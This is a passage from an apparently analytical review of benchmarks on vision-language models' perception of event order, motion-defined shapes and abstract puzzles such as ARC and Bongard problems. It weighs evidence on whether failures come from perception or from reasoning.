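*Burn After Reading* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested ordering with 2,085 picture stories from cartoons, films and photo albums, most five pictures long. Its benchmark, TempVS, has three main tasks. In *event relation*, the model sees a story and judges whether a statement such as "Fred drove his car before he put the groceries on the fence" is true or false. In *sentence ordering*, it sees the pictures in the right order and chooses the matching order for shuffled sentences. In *image ordering*, it reads the story in the right order and sorts the shuffled pictures to match.

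A model may fail these tasks only because it did not recognise the events. Song and colleagues therefore added a grounding test, in which the model must pick the picture that matches a description of one event. A model passes grounding for a question only if it finds every event involved. The accompanying table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o and of InternVL2.5-78B-MPO, an open model that did best on both ordering tasks. "Grounded" scores cover only the questions for which the model passed grounding. The ordering rows use the stories' original captions.

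| Task | Guessing | GPT-4o: all | GPT-4o: grounded | InternVL2.5: all | InternVL2.5: grounded | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two events, true or false | 50% | 58.3% | 60.1% | 58.5% | 59.9% | 82.5% |
| Three events, true or false | 50% | 64.5% | 66.4% | 61.4% | 62.6% | 81.6% |
| Sentence ordering | 20% | 61.5% | 55.3% | 86.3% | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| Image ordering | 20% | 23.0% | 23.5% | 53.8% | 69.7% | 77.9% |

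GPT-4o found both events for 60.3% of the two-event statements, but judged only 60.1% of those statements correctly, about the score it would get by determining the order for a fifth of them and guessing the rest. So for about one in four of all two-event statements, it found both events but got their order wrong. This failure is strange because finding one event in the second picture and the other in the fourth already provides all the information needed to order them.

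The wording of the statements explains some of the errors. The five best models tended to answer "true", as older models did with statements about left and right. Some statements contain no time word and just put one sentence after another. TempVS counts these as false if the sentences are in the wrong order, but a reader could reasonably call them true, since both events did happen. The five models averaged 53.6% on such statements and 63.8% on statements with "before", which is still not very good.

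The sentence-ordering test shows that the models have some ability to order events. When InternVL2.5 recognised every event in a story, it sorted the sentences correctly 96% of the time, which a model with no grasp of order would not do. The score probably overstates its ability somewhat, because it passed this grounding check on only 26% of the stories, presumably those with the most distinct pictures. The wrong options are also random shuffles, which the model can sometimes reject by noticing one misplaced event.

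GPT-4o barely beat guessing on image ordering, even when it had recognised all the events. Asking it to reason step by step raised its image-ordering score from 23.0% to 33.8% and its sentence-ordering score from 61.5% to 81.4%, but made little difference on the true-or-false questions.

In TempVS, Song and colleagues joined the pictures of each story side by side into one wide picture, much like the panels of an abstract puzzle. In a pilot, giving the pictures separately made little difference. Models did worse on events that were close together, with accuracy on two-event statements averaging 54.3% across 13 models for neighbouring pictures and 58.7% for pictures four places apart. Neighbouring pictures tend to look more alike, and in abstract puzzles they may differ by a single dot.

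All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. The results show that a model can do well at recognition and badly at ordering, or the reverse, but not how often this happens in current frontier models.

### Order in newer models

In *Order Matters*, Ianaro, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2026) tested some newer open models. They gave each model the written steps of a recipe and two sets of photographs, one correct and one altered, and asked which set fitted the steps better. Some altered sets had an unrelated picture in place of one photograph, and others had two neighbouring photographs swapped.

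Gemma-4-31B detected the unrelated picture at least 95% of the time at every position. It had more trouble with swaps, detecting 92% of those between the first two photographs but only 58% of those between the fifth and sixth. Guessing would give 50%. These percentages exclude cases in which the model gave no usable answer. This is the same split as in TempVS, since a swap changes only the order and leaves every picture recognisable.

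Ianaro and colleagues attribute the decline to how these models handle position in a long input, and regard it as the same weakness they found in smaller models. The evidence for this is thin. LLaVA-OneVision, with 7 billion parameters, instead did slightly better on late swaps than on early ones. The 58% comes from 20 photo sequences, each tested with seven prompt layouts. The last steps of a recipe may also look more alike than the first ones, for example a dish before and after garnishing.

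The prompt layout also had a large effect. Qwen3.6-27B chose the right set 49% of the time with four of the layouts and 83% with another, although the recipes and photographs were the same.

In a second test, Ianaro and colleagues left out the text. The model saw four historical pictures, such as Sputnik, Gagarin, Apollo 11 and the surface of the Moon, in random order and had to put them in chronological order. Four pictures have 24 possible orders, so guessing succeeds about 4% of the time. Of ten such sequences, LLaVA-OneVision got none right, LLaVA-Critic one, Qwen3.6-27B three and Gemma-4-31B seven. LLaVA-Critic answered "D-C-B-A" eight times, whatever the pictures showed.

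Ianaro and colleagues conclude more than their results show. They say that even a model with 31 billion parameters can't reliably recover the order of events from pictures, although these models answer correctly in text, for instance when asked whether the Wright brothers flew before the Second World War. But they report no scores for questions in text. Qwen3.6-27B ordered three of the ten sequences correctly and gave no usable answer on the other seven, so it failed because it didn't finish, not because it got the order wrong. With only ten sequences, Gemma's true accuracy could be anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

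The test also measures historical knowledge more than perception. Nothing in a picture of the temple at Karnak shows that it was built after the pyramids at Giza. A solver who sees both perfectly but doesn't know Egyptian history would have to guess.

### Beyond "before" and "after"

TempVS and the historical pictures test only which event came first. But because events take time, two events can be related in many other ways. In 1983, the computer scientist James Allen listed 13 relations between two intervals of time, and Ianaro and colleagues use his list to show how little their own test covers.

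The number follows from a simple count. Imagine a red lamp and a blue lamp that each go on once and off once.

- If red goes on first, it can go off before blue goes on, at the moment blue goes on, while blue is on, together with blue, or after blue. This gives five relations.
- If both go on together, red can go off first, at the same time or last, which gives three more.
- If red goes on while blue is already on, it can again go off first, at the same time or last, for another three.
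- Red can also go on at the exact moment blue goes off, or at some point after that. These are the last two.

TempVS tests only two of the 13 relations, "before" and its converse "after", because each event has its own picture. Song and colleagues removed stories with verbs such as "belong" and "love", which describe lasting states, to prevent events from overlapping. The historical pictures cover the same two relations. Neither set tests the other eleven, in which one event starts just as the other ends, or the two happen partly or wholly at the same time.

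Abstract pictures can easily show things that overlap in time. If a row of three panels has a triangle in all of them and a dot in only the last two, the dot appears after the triangle, but both last until the end. A model could answer every "before" and "after" question in TempVS correctly and still miss that the two shapes end together.

### Shapes that exist only in motion

*Time Blindness*, by Upadhyay and colleagues, introduces SpookyBench, a benchmark of 451 videos in which no single frame contains anything a model could recognise. Each frame looks like static on an old television, but when the video plays, a viewer sees a word, an object or a moving scene.

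To hide a word, the software creates two fields of random black and white dots, A and B. It fills the letters with dots from A and the background with dots from B, then moves the two fields in opposite directions. At time t, the dot in column x and row y is

- A(x, y + vt) inside the letters
- B(x, y − vt) outside them

where v is the speed, and dots that leave the picture at one edge return at the other. Each frame by itself is just random dots. But within the letters, every dot in the next frame matches the dot v rows away in the current one, and in the background it matches the dot v rows away in the other direction. Comparing two frames is therefore enough, in principle, to recover the word.

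Six people identified 98% of the hidden contents, while all the models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 0%. Upadhyay and colleagues accepted several answers for objects and scenes, and a more lenient check by a language model also gave 0%, so strict marking doesn't explain the result. Qwen models often answered "clock" or "coffee cup" regardless of the video.

Low frame rates could contribute to the models' failures, because people need a high frame rate too. Three people watched 120 of the videos at different rates. They identified about 95% at 20 or 30 frames per second, 59% at 10, 13% at 5 and none at 1. A model that receives one frame per second therefore gets a version that none of them could solve. But GPT-4o and three small Qwen models scored 0% at every rate up to 30, so sampling can't be the only problem for them. The experiment didn't include the Gemini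 models, so sampling remains a possible explanation for their failures.

Resolution may also matter. The dots are only one to three pixels wide, so a model that shrinks each frame before encoding it will blur them together and lose the pattern before it can compare frames.

Upadhyay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 400 of the videos, but both still scored 0% on the rest. They also trained two vision systems without a language model to judge whether a video contained any hidden shape, and neither did better than chance. One of them, V-JEPA 2, processes 64 frames at once, so the difficulty isn't limited to systems that process one frame at a time. But 400 videos is a small training set, and a larger one might give a different result.

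In the most informative experiment, an ordinary computer-vision program measured how the dots moved and drew the borders between regions of different motion onto the frames. GPT-4o's score rose from 0% to 59.1%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 0% to 51.5%. GPT-4o identified 83.3% of the objects and 56.2% of the words, but only 3.5% of the moving scenes, where the borders came out fragmented. So for words and objects, much of the difficulty was in extracting the motion, since the models could often recognise what the borders showed once they were drawn.

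A passage in the paper on noise levels mentions 85.7% accuracy on the clearest words, which doesn't fit the reported results of zero for every model on the original videos. The newest models tested are from 2025, so the zeros may not hold for the frontier models of late 2026. A model that can write and run programs could also compute the motion borders, since the method is decades old.

### Frontier models on everyday scenes

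*Humanity's Sixth Sense* does include recent frontier models. Its 522 free-text questions ask about things that a picture or video implies but doesn't show directly, such as whether a car would fit into a gap or where a train will go after someone switches the track. People got 93.1% right, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 25 models in the paper, got 53.6%. Gemini 4 Argon has 55.4% on the current Scale Labs leaderboard, but both models' scores have a margin of error of about four points, so the difference is too small to count as a real lead.

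| | Stills (288 questions) | Videos (234 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 91.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.6% | 51.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.5% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.3% | 36.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra without the picture or video | 2.4% | 11.7% |

Videos were harder than stills for 23 of the 25 models, and the average difference was 7.3 points. The real difference may be larger, because GPT-6 Astra could guess more answers without seeing the videos than without seeing the stills. But the two sets contain different questions, and models receive video in different ways, so the difference doesn't measure only how well models perceive time. Most of the gap between GPT-6 Astra and people already appears in the stills.

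GPT-6 Astra did better on questions about what happened earlier or what will happen next (58.2% correct) than on questions about social situations (46.1%). Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 wrong answers from all the models by cause, and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to failures to infer something hidden, and only 5% to reasoning. When models wrongly predicted what would happen next, the most common cause (42%) was a spatial error, misjudging which way something was facing.

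The 53% is based on a much broader definition of perception than reading the colour of a cell correctly. Guo and colleagues count judgements of size and fit as perception, and they rejected any question that a sharp close-up would settle.

Models did worse on a finer test of temporal order. One task in *Not Another Text Benchmark (2026)* requires telling similar video frames apart by their place in the sequence, and more than half the models scored below chance. People also did poorly, though better than chance, so the task itself partly explains the low scores.

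SpaceCast-Bench, from Zhejiang University, tests whether a model that has seen a real room can work out where things are after a change described only in text. Someone may have moved, turned or removed an object, or rotated the whole layout. Leiphone's *VLM 在预测性空间推理上的缺口还有多大*, a Chinese news report from November 2026, gives results for 21 models on 3,862 questions about 182 rooms. The best model scored 58.0%, compared with 87.2% for people and 25.9% for guessing.

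Some models did better on questions about rotating the whole room than on questions about changing one object, so a larger visible change does not always make a question harder. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 69.4% of the questions about rotated rooms correctly and 45.3% of those about local changes. This may be because a rotation changes every direction in the same way, while moving one object changes only some relations.

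When the researchers added the position, size and orientation of the objects as text, the closed models improved by 30.7 points on average and the general open models by 10.9. This suggests that much of the closed models' difficulty was in recovering the layout from the pictures. With coordinates in the prompt, though, they can calculate many of the answers, so the improvement doesn't show that they can visualize the change. Leiphone also reports that having an image generator draw the changed room gave smaller and less consistent gains, partly because the generators often drew it wrong.

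### From scenes to abstract panels

Of these benchmarks, only SpookyBench uses abstract stimuli, and its hidden content is still a familiar word, object or scene. TempVS uses cartoons, film stills and photographs, and the others use recipes, historical pictures and everyday scenes. Such material can make a test easier than an abstract puzzle, because a model can use world knowledge to predict that batter comes before cake, or harder, because a cluttered room is more difficult to interpret than a few shapes on a white background.

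Models' scores of zero on SpookyBench have little bearing on Bongard problems, Raven's matrices or the first two versions of ARC, because nothing in those tests moves. The scores may not matter much for the games in ARC-AGI-3 either, as long as the model can read the grid after each step without comparing it with earlier grids.

Order matters much more, because reversing it can reverse the rule. The same three panels can show a figure gaining one dot at each step or losing one, depending on their order. Exchanging the input and output of an ARC pair can turn "fill in the outline" into "hollow out the solid". A model that reads every panel correctly but confuses their order will find a rule that fits what it saw and apply it in the wrong direction. This perceptual error would look like a reasoning failure in an end-to-end score.

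A test for this would be easy to build. It could show each row of panels once forwards and once backwards, and ask each time whether the figure is gaining or losing dots. The model would get a point only if both answers were right, as in the pair scoring on What'sUp. Separate questions about the number of dots in each panel would show whether the model had read them correctly. None of the benchmarks above includes such a test, so they don't measure how often current frontier models make this mistake with abstract panels.

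## Experiments that give the model a description of the picture

Researchers have a model work from a written description of the picture to find out whether it misread the puzzle or missed its rule. If the score rises sharply, reading the picture was probably a large part of the problem. How much of the gain can be attributed to this depends on who wrote the description and what else it reveals.

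### How much could perfect perception add?

The end-to-end score is a model's accuracy when it gets the picture and must give the final answer in one go. It combines two cases:

score = P(seen right) × P(solved if seen right) + P(seen wrong) × P(solved if seen wrong)

"Seen right" means that the model has correctly read everything in the puzzle that affects the answer. With perfect perception, the model would see every puzzle right, and its score would equal P(solved if seen right). Perfect perception can therefore raise the score by at most P(solved if seen right) minus the present score.

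Two models with the same score can gain very different amounts from perfect perception. Suppose the first reads 40% of the puzzles correctly, solves 60% of those, and solves 10% of the ones it misreads. Its score is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 30%, and perfect perception could add another 30 points. The second reads 90% correctly, solves 32% of those, and solves 12% of the ones it misreads. Its score is also 30%, but perfect perception could add 2 points.

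This calculation assumes that the misread puzzles, once read correctly, would be as easy to solve as the others. They may well be harder, since a crowded picture can make the puzzle harder to read and its rule harder to work out. In that case the real gain would be smaller than calculated.

Nobody can observe P(solved if seen right) directly, so researchers use the score on a text version of the puzzle instead. The *text-image gap* is a model's accuracy on the text version of a puzzle minus its accuracy on the picture version. It equals the possible gain from perfect perception only if the text contains exactly what a perfect viewer would see and the model reasons equally well from text and from pictures. Neither condition quite holds, because shapes can be hard to recognize in rows of digits, and a description in words can mention them explicitly.

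### Describing one picture at a time

Wang and colleagues, who argue in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that perception is the main obstacle on ARC-style tests, ran the fullest set of these experiments. They split the work into two stages. First, a vision-language model describes each picture in a separate request. The requests must be separate because a model that saw all the pictures at once could work out the rule and include it in the descriptions. Then a model receives all the pictures with their descriptions and solves the puzzle.

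The experiments used three sets of puzzles, Mini-ARC, Bongard-LOGO and ACRE. In one series, the same model wrote the descriptions and solved the puzzles. In another, a stronger model wrote the descriptions and a weaker one solved the puzzles. The last column of the table shows the share of the gap between the two models that the stronger model's descriptions closed.

| Test (weaker and stronger model) | Weaker alone | With its own descriptions | With the stronger model's | Stronger alone | Gap closed |
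|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 8.05% | 20.13% | 32.89% | 34.22% | 95% |
| Mini-ARC (GPT-4o, o1) | 8.05% | 20.13% | 31.54% | 52.03% | 53% |
| Bongard-LOGO (GPT-4o, o1) | 62% | 73% | 80% | 78% | 113% |
| ACRE (LLaVA-1.5, GPT-4o) | 22% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 93% | 85% |

The models gained 11 to 12.5 points on each test when given their own descriptions of the pictures, but the significance of these gains depends on how often guessing would succeed. On Mini-ARC, where the solver must produce a whole grid and guessing almost never works, GPT-4o went from solving about 12 of 149 tasks to about 30. On Bongard-LOGO, guessing gives 50%, so a rise from 62% to 73% nearly doubles the margin over guessing, though the sample appears to be only 100 tasks. ACRE questions have three possible answers, so guessing would give about 33% if every question counted separately. LLaVA-1.5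 would then have gone from below the guessing rate to roughly that rate, which is little evidence about its reasoning.

The second-stage model had both the pictures and the text, so it might have improved simply because it had two sources. Wang and colleagues checked this by removing the pictures. On Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o scored 62% with pictures only, 70% with text only and 73% with both. On ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 scored 22%, 32% and 34.5%, in the same order. Most of the gain came from the text alone. They did not run this check on Mini-ARC, where the relative gain was largest.

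### Descriptions from a stronger model

The ACRE result is the best evidence in this set for a perception bottleneck. LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023, scored 82.5% when given GPT-4o's descriptions of what was in each picture, so it could evidently do most of the causal reasoning. However, recognising objects may not have been its only difficulty with the pictures, since an ACRE puzzle contains several and early LLaVA models were built to handle one at a time.

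The shares in the last column probably overstate the role of perception, because the stronger model had to solve each puzzle in one stage while the weaker one worked in two. GPT-4o's own descriptions, which contain nothing that GPT-4o couldn't see, already closed 46% of its gap to Claude on Mini-ARC and 69% of its gap to o1 on Bongard-LOGO. Some of the apparent gain from better perception therefore comes from the two-stage procedure. A fairer comparison would let the stronger model work from its own descriptions too. The stronger model would presumably score higher, and the weaker model would then have closed less of the gap.

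On Mini-ARC, the conclusion also depends on the choice of stronger model. GPT-4o did about equally well with Claude's descriptions and with o1's, although o1 by itself scored 18 points higher than Claude. The descriptions therefore did not pass o1's advantage over Claude on to GPT-4o.

Wang and colleagues suggest that o1's training data may have included Mini-ARC. They point out that o1 does worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ARC itself, which would be odd if o1 were simply better at such puzzles. Alternatively, o1 may reason better on small grids, since OpenAI trained it to reason at length before answering, which GPT-4o does not do by default. In that case, nearly half of GPT-4o's deficit relative to o1 would be due to reasoning. The ranking on ARC is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because larger grids and harder rules may require different abilities. Testing the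 models on new puzzles in the Mini-ARC format could distinguish the two explanations.

### Sorting the wrong answers

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on a sample of tasks and assigned each wrong answer to one of four steps, from perceiving the demonstrations to applying the rule. If several steps went wrong, they counted only the earliest. They left out o1 and Claude because they did not have those models' full reasoning.

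The next table combines the two perception steps and the two reasoning steps. Its last column gives the number of solved tasks divided by the number of tasks without a perception error, which is a rough estimate of P(solved if seen right).

| Test and source of descriptions | Tasks | Perception errors | Reasoning errors | Solved | Solved if seen right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, none | 50 | 39 | 5 | 6 | 55% |
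| Mini-ARC, own | 50 | 24 | 13 | 13 | 50% |
| Bongard-LOGO, none | 100 | 32 | 6 | 62 | 91% |
| Bongard-LOGO, own | 100 | 13 | 14 | 73 | 84% |
| ACRE, none | 50 | 32 | 6 | 12 | 67% |
| ACRE, own | 50 | 25 | 7 | 18 | 72% |
| ACRE, GPT-4o's | 50 | 0 | 9 | 41 | 82% |

Without descriptions, perception errors account for 103 of the 120 failures, or 86%, but perfect perception would not necessarily prevent all of these failures. Each failure is classified by its earliest error, so if a model misreads a grid and would also have missed the rule, the failure counts as a perception error. The reasoning error appears only after the misreading is gone. On Mini-ARC, perception errors fell from 39 to 24 with descriptions, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, so GPT-4o solved only 7 more tasks.

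The last column gives a better estimate of what perfect perception would achieve. On Mini-ARC, GPT-4o solved 12% of the sampled tasks from pictures alone. The estimate suggests that with perfect perception it would solve about half and still fail the rest. This is rough because it is based on 13 tasks solved out of 26, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 30% and 70%.

The ACRE results can be used to check the method. Based on the first two ACRE rows, LLaVA-1.5 would solve 67% or 72% of the tasks if it saw everything correctly. With GPT-4o's descriptions, which removed all the perception errors, it solved 82%. The prediction was reasonably close given the small samples.

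The column's figures for Bongard-LOGO are too high. A model that misreads the drawings still has an even chance of guessing the answer, and the sorting counts a lucky guess as a solved task. If 32 misread tasks ended in wrong answers, about 32 other misread tasks probably ended in right ones. That leaves 36 tasks read correctly, of which GPT-4o solved 30, or 83%. The same correction gives 81% for the run with GPT-4o's own descriptions. GPT-4o scored 80% with o1's descriptions, so these may have helped nearly as much as better perception could.

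### What the descriptions contained

The sorting also depends on what counts as misperceiving. In Wang and colleagues' example of a perception error, the model wrote that the cells with a 3 had stayed in place, although the object they formed had turned. They conclude that the model misperceived the output grid. But it could have read both grids correctly and settled too quickly on the rule "the 3s stay and everything else disappears", and its written reasoning would look much the same. Noticing that an object has turned requires comparing two grids, which researchers could reasonably classify as either perception or reasoning.

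The mention of "3s" suggests that GPT-4o may have received the Mini-ARC grids as numbers, either beside the coloured pictures or in place of them. In the published prompt for the Mini-ARC descriptions, 0 is the background and other values stand for colours, and the sample description refers to "value 3", never to green. If GPT-4o had only numbers, its Mini-ARC errors were failures to find objects in lists of digits, which a better vision encoder would not fix. The Bongard-LOGO and ACRE results don't have this problem.

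The sample description is also wrong. In the puzzle it describes, a yellow cell's position within a two-by-two block determines how far the green object turns. The yellow cell is in the lower left of the block, but the description puts it in the upper right. It also moves two green cells up a row and treats a third, which touches them at a corner, as a separate object. It gets the number of cells of each colour right. This may be an unlucky example, but it helps explain why the model's own descriptions left 24 perception errors in 50 tasks.

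The prompt asks for the shapes and locations of objects, notes that objects can be large or overlap, and asks for "any additional patterns". Wang and colleagues regard these as ordinary features of human perception. They argue that the descriptions can't make the rule easier to find, because each draws on only one picture, and that the extra text if anything makes it slightly harder. Their claim that the descriptions can't help seems too strong, because telling a solver to think in objects rules out many hypotheses about single cells, rows and columns. Writing about every picture in turn also gives the model more steps to work in, and the run without pictures doesn't control for that.

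Wang and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They don't claim that language is the best format or that it preserves the whole structure of a task, and they accept that sorting errors by hand is partly subjective. They restrict their conclusion to this type of abstract puzzle and the models they tested. All of those models are more than a year old, and the main results come from GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5, which are much weaker than the frontier models of late 2026.

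### Seeing something and using it

If a model improves when it works from its own description of the picture, it could already extract the facts in that description but didn't use them when it had to solve the puzzle in one go. It is then questionable to call the failure a "perception error", as it was for Llama 3.2, which could tell left from right when asked one way but not another.

In *Caption This, Reason That*, Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025) attribute such failures to integration, meaning the use of visual information in reasoning. Their pictures show everyday objects, such as chairs, in one of four corners. A model may have to report where an object is, compare two objects, ignore distractors, or remember an object while irrelevant frames are shown. Harder tasks combine several of these. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, four versions of each task: pictures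 only, pictures with the model's own captions, its own captions only, and exact captions generated from the data behind the pictures.

| Task | Pictures | Pictures and own captions | Own captions | Exact captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving an object's category | 83.7% | 77.5% | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| Perceiving an object's location | 44.3% | 54.5% | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Remembering an object's location | 42.2% | 59.3% | 69.1% | 89.6% |
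| Attending to an object by its location | 57.5% | 55.8% | 75.6% | 66.0% |
| Hardest combined tasks on location | 29.3% | 36.5% | 46.7% | 61.3% |

Categories were easy in every version, and the captions mattered mainly for location. On the basic location tasks, the model's own captions added 29 points and exact captions another 26. The first gain fits the integration account, because the model supplied all the information itself. The second gain comes from correcting what the model had misread or left out. The model therefore seems to have trouble both integrating information and reading the picture, in about equal measure. Own and exact captions clearly did not give comparable results for location, although Weng and colleagues describe them as comparable.

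Adding the pictures back to the captions made the results worse, by 18 points on the basic location tasks. Since the captions were the same, the drop must have come from the model attending to the pictures or handling the longer input less well. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, however, adding the pictures helped slightly. The models and tasks differ too much to say why the results differed.

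The attention row also shows that the model was better at finding an object by its location with its own captions than with exact ones. Extra details or more familiar wording in its own captions could explain this. A model's score on accurate text is therefore not necessarily the highest it could reach.

Weng and colleagues report comparable improvements for GPT-4o and the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, so small model size isn't the whole explanation. They think a better chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer, should overcome the problem. Their prompts already suggested step-by-step reasoning, but the models did not reliably write down the locations. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) supports the general diagnosis with newer evidence that the models it covers can make the separate visual judgements without explicit reasoning but have more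 difficulty combining them, though its benchmarks don't use abstract pictures.

### Separating the steps without removing the pictures

Vaishnav and Tammet (2025), in *A Cognitive Paradigm Approach to Probe the Perception-Reasoning Interface in VLMs*, added an intermediate condition that helps explain where such gains come from. They used 500 Bongard-style problems made from photographs. In each problem, six photographs fit a rule, such as "a group photo at a wedding reception", six don't, and the model must decide whether a thirteenth does. In the first condition, the model saw all 13 photographs at once. In the intermediate condition, it first saw the 12 examples and wrote down the rule, then applied that rule to the last photograph. In the third, it described each photograph separately and solved the problem from the descriptions alone.

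GPT-4o scored 80.0%, 88.0% and 92.8% in these conditions, and Gemini 2.0 scored 82.2%, 86.8% and 93.6%. People average 91%. GPT-4o gained 8 of its 12.8 points while still working from photographs, just by finding the rule before judging the last one. Anyone comparing only the first and last conditions would have attributed the whole gain to perception.

GPT-4o's errors also suggest a cause other than poor perception, namely the familiar bias towards answering "yes". When shown all the photographs at once, it accepted 93.6% of those that fit the rule but rejected only 66.4% of those that didn't. With descriptions, both figures were 92.8%, so the entire gain came from photographs that it had wrongly accepted.

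Weaker models had more trouble writing the descriptions. Llama-Vision-11B scored 53.4% with its own descriptions, hardly better than guessing, and 84.2% with GPT-4o's. The 90-billion-parameter version scored 55.1% and 91.0%. Qwen2.5-14B, a language model that can't take images as input, scored 93.0% with GPT-4o's descriptions, about the same as GPT-4o itself. On these problems, then, stronger reasoning added fairly little once a model had a good description.

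This method is easiest to apply to photographs, because a sentence can say that a photograph shows a wedding. The exact curve of an abstract figure is much harder to put into words, and Vaishnav and Tammet themselves doubt that descriptions suit purely geometric rules. Even with photographs, descriptions don't always suffice. On a set showing people interacting with objects, GPT-4o scored 68.5% with all pictures at once and 77.3% with descriptions, while people scored 91.4%.

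Describing each picture separately can also leave out the features needed to solve the original Bongard problems. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) argues that the essence of these problems is defining new perceptual features for each one. A single drawing doesn't show whether the relevant feature is the number of corners, the direction of a spiral or the gap between two lines. If the description omits that feature, reasoning can't recover it, so a score based on such descriptions may underestimate what a perfect viewer could do.

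Programs can record geometry more exactly than sentences can. Vaishnav and Tammet (2026) use this in *Symbolic Grounding Reveals Representational Bottlenecks in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, which tests models on Bongard-LOGO, where short drawing programs generate the figures. They compare vision-language models that get the drawings with language models that get symbolic input derived from them. Symbolic input has its own bias, because a program lists a figure's strokes and so already determines whether two crossing lines count as two lines or as four pieces. Working that out is a large part of solving some Bongard-LOGO problems.

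### ARC as text and as pictures

ARC suits this comparison because each grid has an exact text version, a table with one digit per cell. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that GPT-4 did substantially worse with pictures than with text on ConceptARC, a set of simple ARC-style tasks. Each task focuses on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

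In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on all 480 ConceptARC tasks with three stronger models. In both versions, the model had to state the rule and write the complete answer as digits. The researchers also tested each version with Python available, so that the models could use code to analyse the pictures.

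| Model | Text | Pictures | Gap | Text, with Python | Pictures, with Python | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 71.5 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 55.0 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 48.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 61.8 | 60.4% | 5.8% | 54.6 |

People scored 73% on the pictures. o3 scored higher than that when it had text, but far lower when it had the same pictures. Raising its reasoning effort from low to medium increased its score with text from 68.3% to 77.1%, but with pictures it scored 6.7% at low effort and 5.6% at medium. Access to Python made little difference to o3's score on text but raised its score on pictures fivefold, apparently because o3 used computer-vision programs to read the grids. This is what one would expect if reading the pictures was the main obstacle.

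The 71.5-point gap may include pictures that o3 understood. The models often got the size of a grid wrong, and an answer of the wrong size fails even if the rule is perfect. For the runs with Python, Beger and colleagues therefore judged the rules separately from the grids. With pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. The figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude. The models sometimes saw a picture well enough to find the rule but not to write out every cell correctly.

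The text scores have the reverse problem, because models sometimes reached correct grids through rules the designers didn't intend. In one task, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. From the text version, Claude inferred that it should find the colour numbers that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and happened to give the correct grid, but someone looking at the picture would be unlikely to think of it, since colours in a picture have no numbers. About 27% of o3's correct grids in the text version came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

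With text and Python, o3 produced both a correct grid and the intended rule on about 55% of the tasks. If it also found the intended rule every time its grid was wrong, the total would be about 80%. With pictures, it found the intended rule on 40% of the tasks. The gap in finding the rule is therefore roughly 15 to 40 points, compared with 46 points for getting the complete grid right. Perception was still a serious obstacle for o3, but it interfered with the reasoning less than the difference in grid scores suggests.

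The models' rules mentioned cells, rows, columns and values more often than people's rules did, and objects and shapes less often. This analysis covers only text versions and correct answers, and Beger and colleagues call it preliminary. But if models don't reason in terms of objects by default, prompts to describe objects, like those Wang and colleagues used, may well help them find the rule.

Nearly all published ARC evaluations use the text version, according to Beger and colleagues. A weak vision encoder could lower scores only in evaluations that show the grids as pictures. Poor perception could explain low scores on the text version only if "perception" includes finding shapes in a table of digits.

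### What text alone leaves unsolved

Newer results on text leave much room for reasoning errors, even with no picture to misread. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tests recent open models on 1,600 newly generated tasks, 100 for each ConceptARC concept, written as rows of digits. Because the tasks are new, the models can't have memorised the answers. Qwen3.5-27B did best, with 63.5% of the test grids correct, followed by Gemma-4-31B with 58.0%.

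Qwen3.5-27B scored 83.3% on tasks about the centre of a grid or object and 80.7% on extending lines to a boundary, but only 40.3% on order, 36.3% on sameness and difference, and 33.3% on counting. For this model, logical relations were harder than most spatial ones, even though the text gave it the exact colour of every cell. If text were equivalent to perfect perception, the model would solve only about a third of the counting tasks it saw correctly, and a better vision encoder could not raise its counting score above that.

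Presenting a picture as a table of digits may make the task harder. To decide whether two shapes are the same, the model must first reconstruct them from several rows of text, and it may fail at that step even if it can compare shapes. We therefore can't attribute all the low scores on tables to reasoning errors, just as we can't attribute all the low scores on pictures to perception errors.

Mondorf and colleagues also used ten test grids per task, while ConceptARC has three. Even the best model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the tasks. It often used a rule that worked for only some grids, or applied the right rule inconsistently.

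## Testing each step of the same puzzle

Replacing a picture with text removes every visual difficulty at once, so the text-image gap can't show which part of reading the picture went wrong. A *stage probe* is a small question about one step of a puzzle, such as what a cell contains or what a single move would do. When a model fails a puzzle, its answers to several stage probes about the same picture can show where the errors start.

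*Are Large Vision Language Models Good Game Players?* (2025) already had separate tasks for perceiving a board, following the rules and playing the game. More recent work tests each step on the same puzzles the model has to solve and checks whether fixing the weak step improves the final score.

### Why written reasoning is a poor guide

Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest error in the models' written reasoning. This method works only if the text reflects what the model saw. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) points out that models can reach correct answers through steps that misdescribe the picture.

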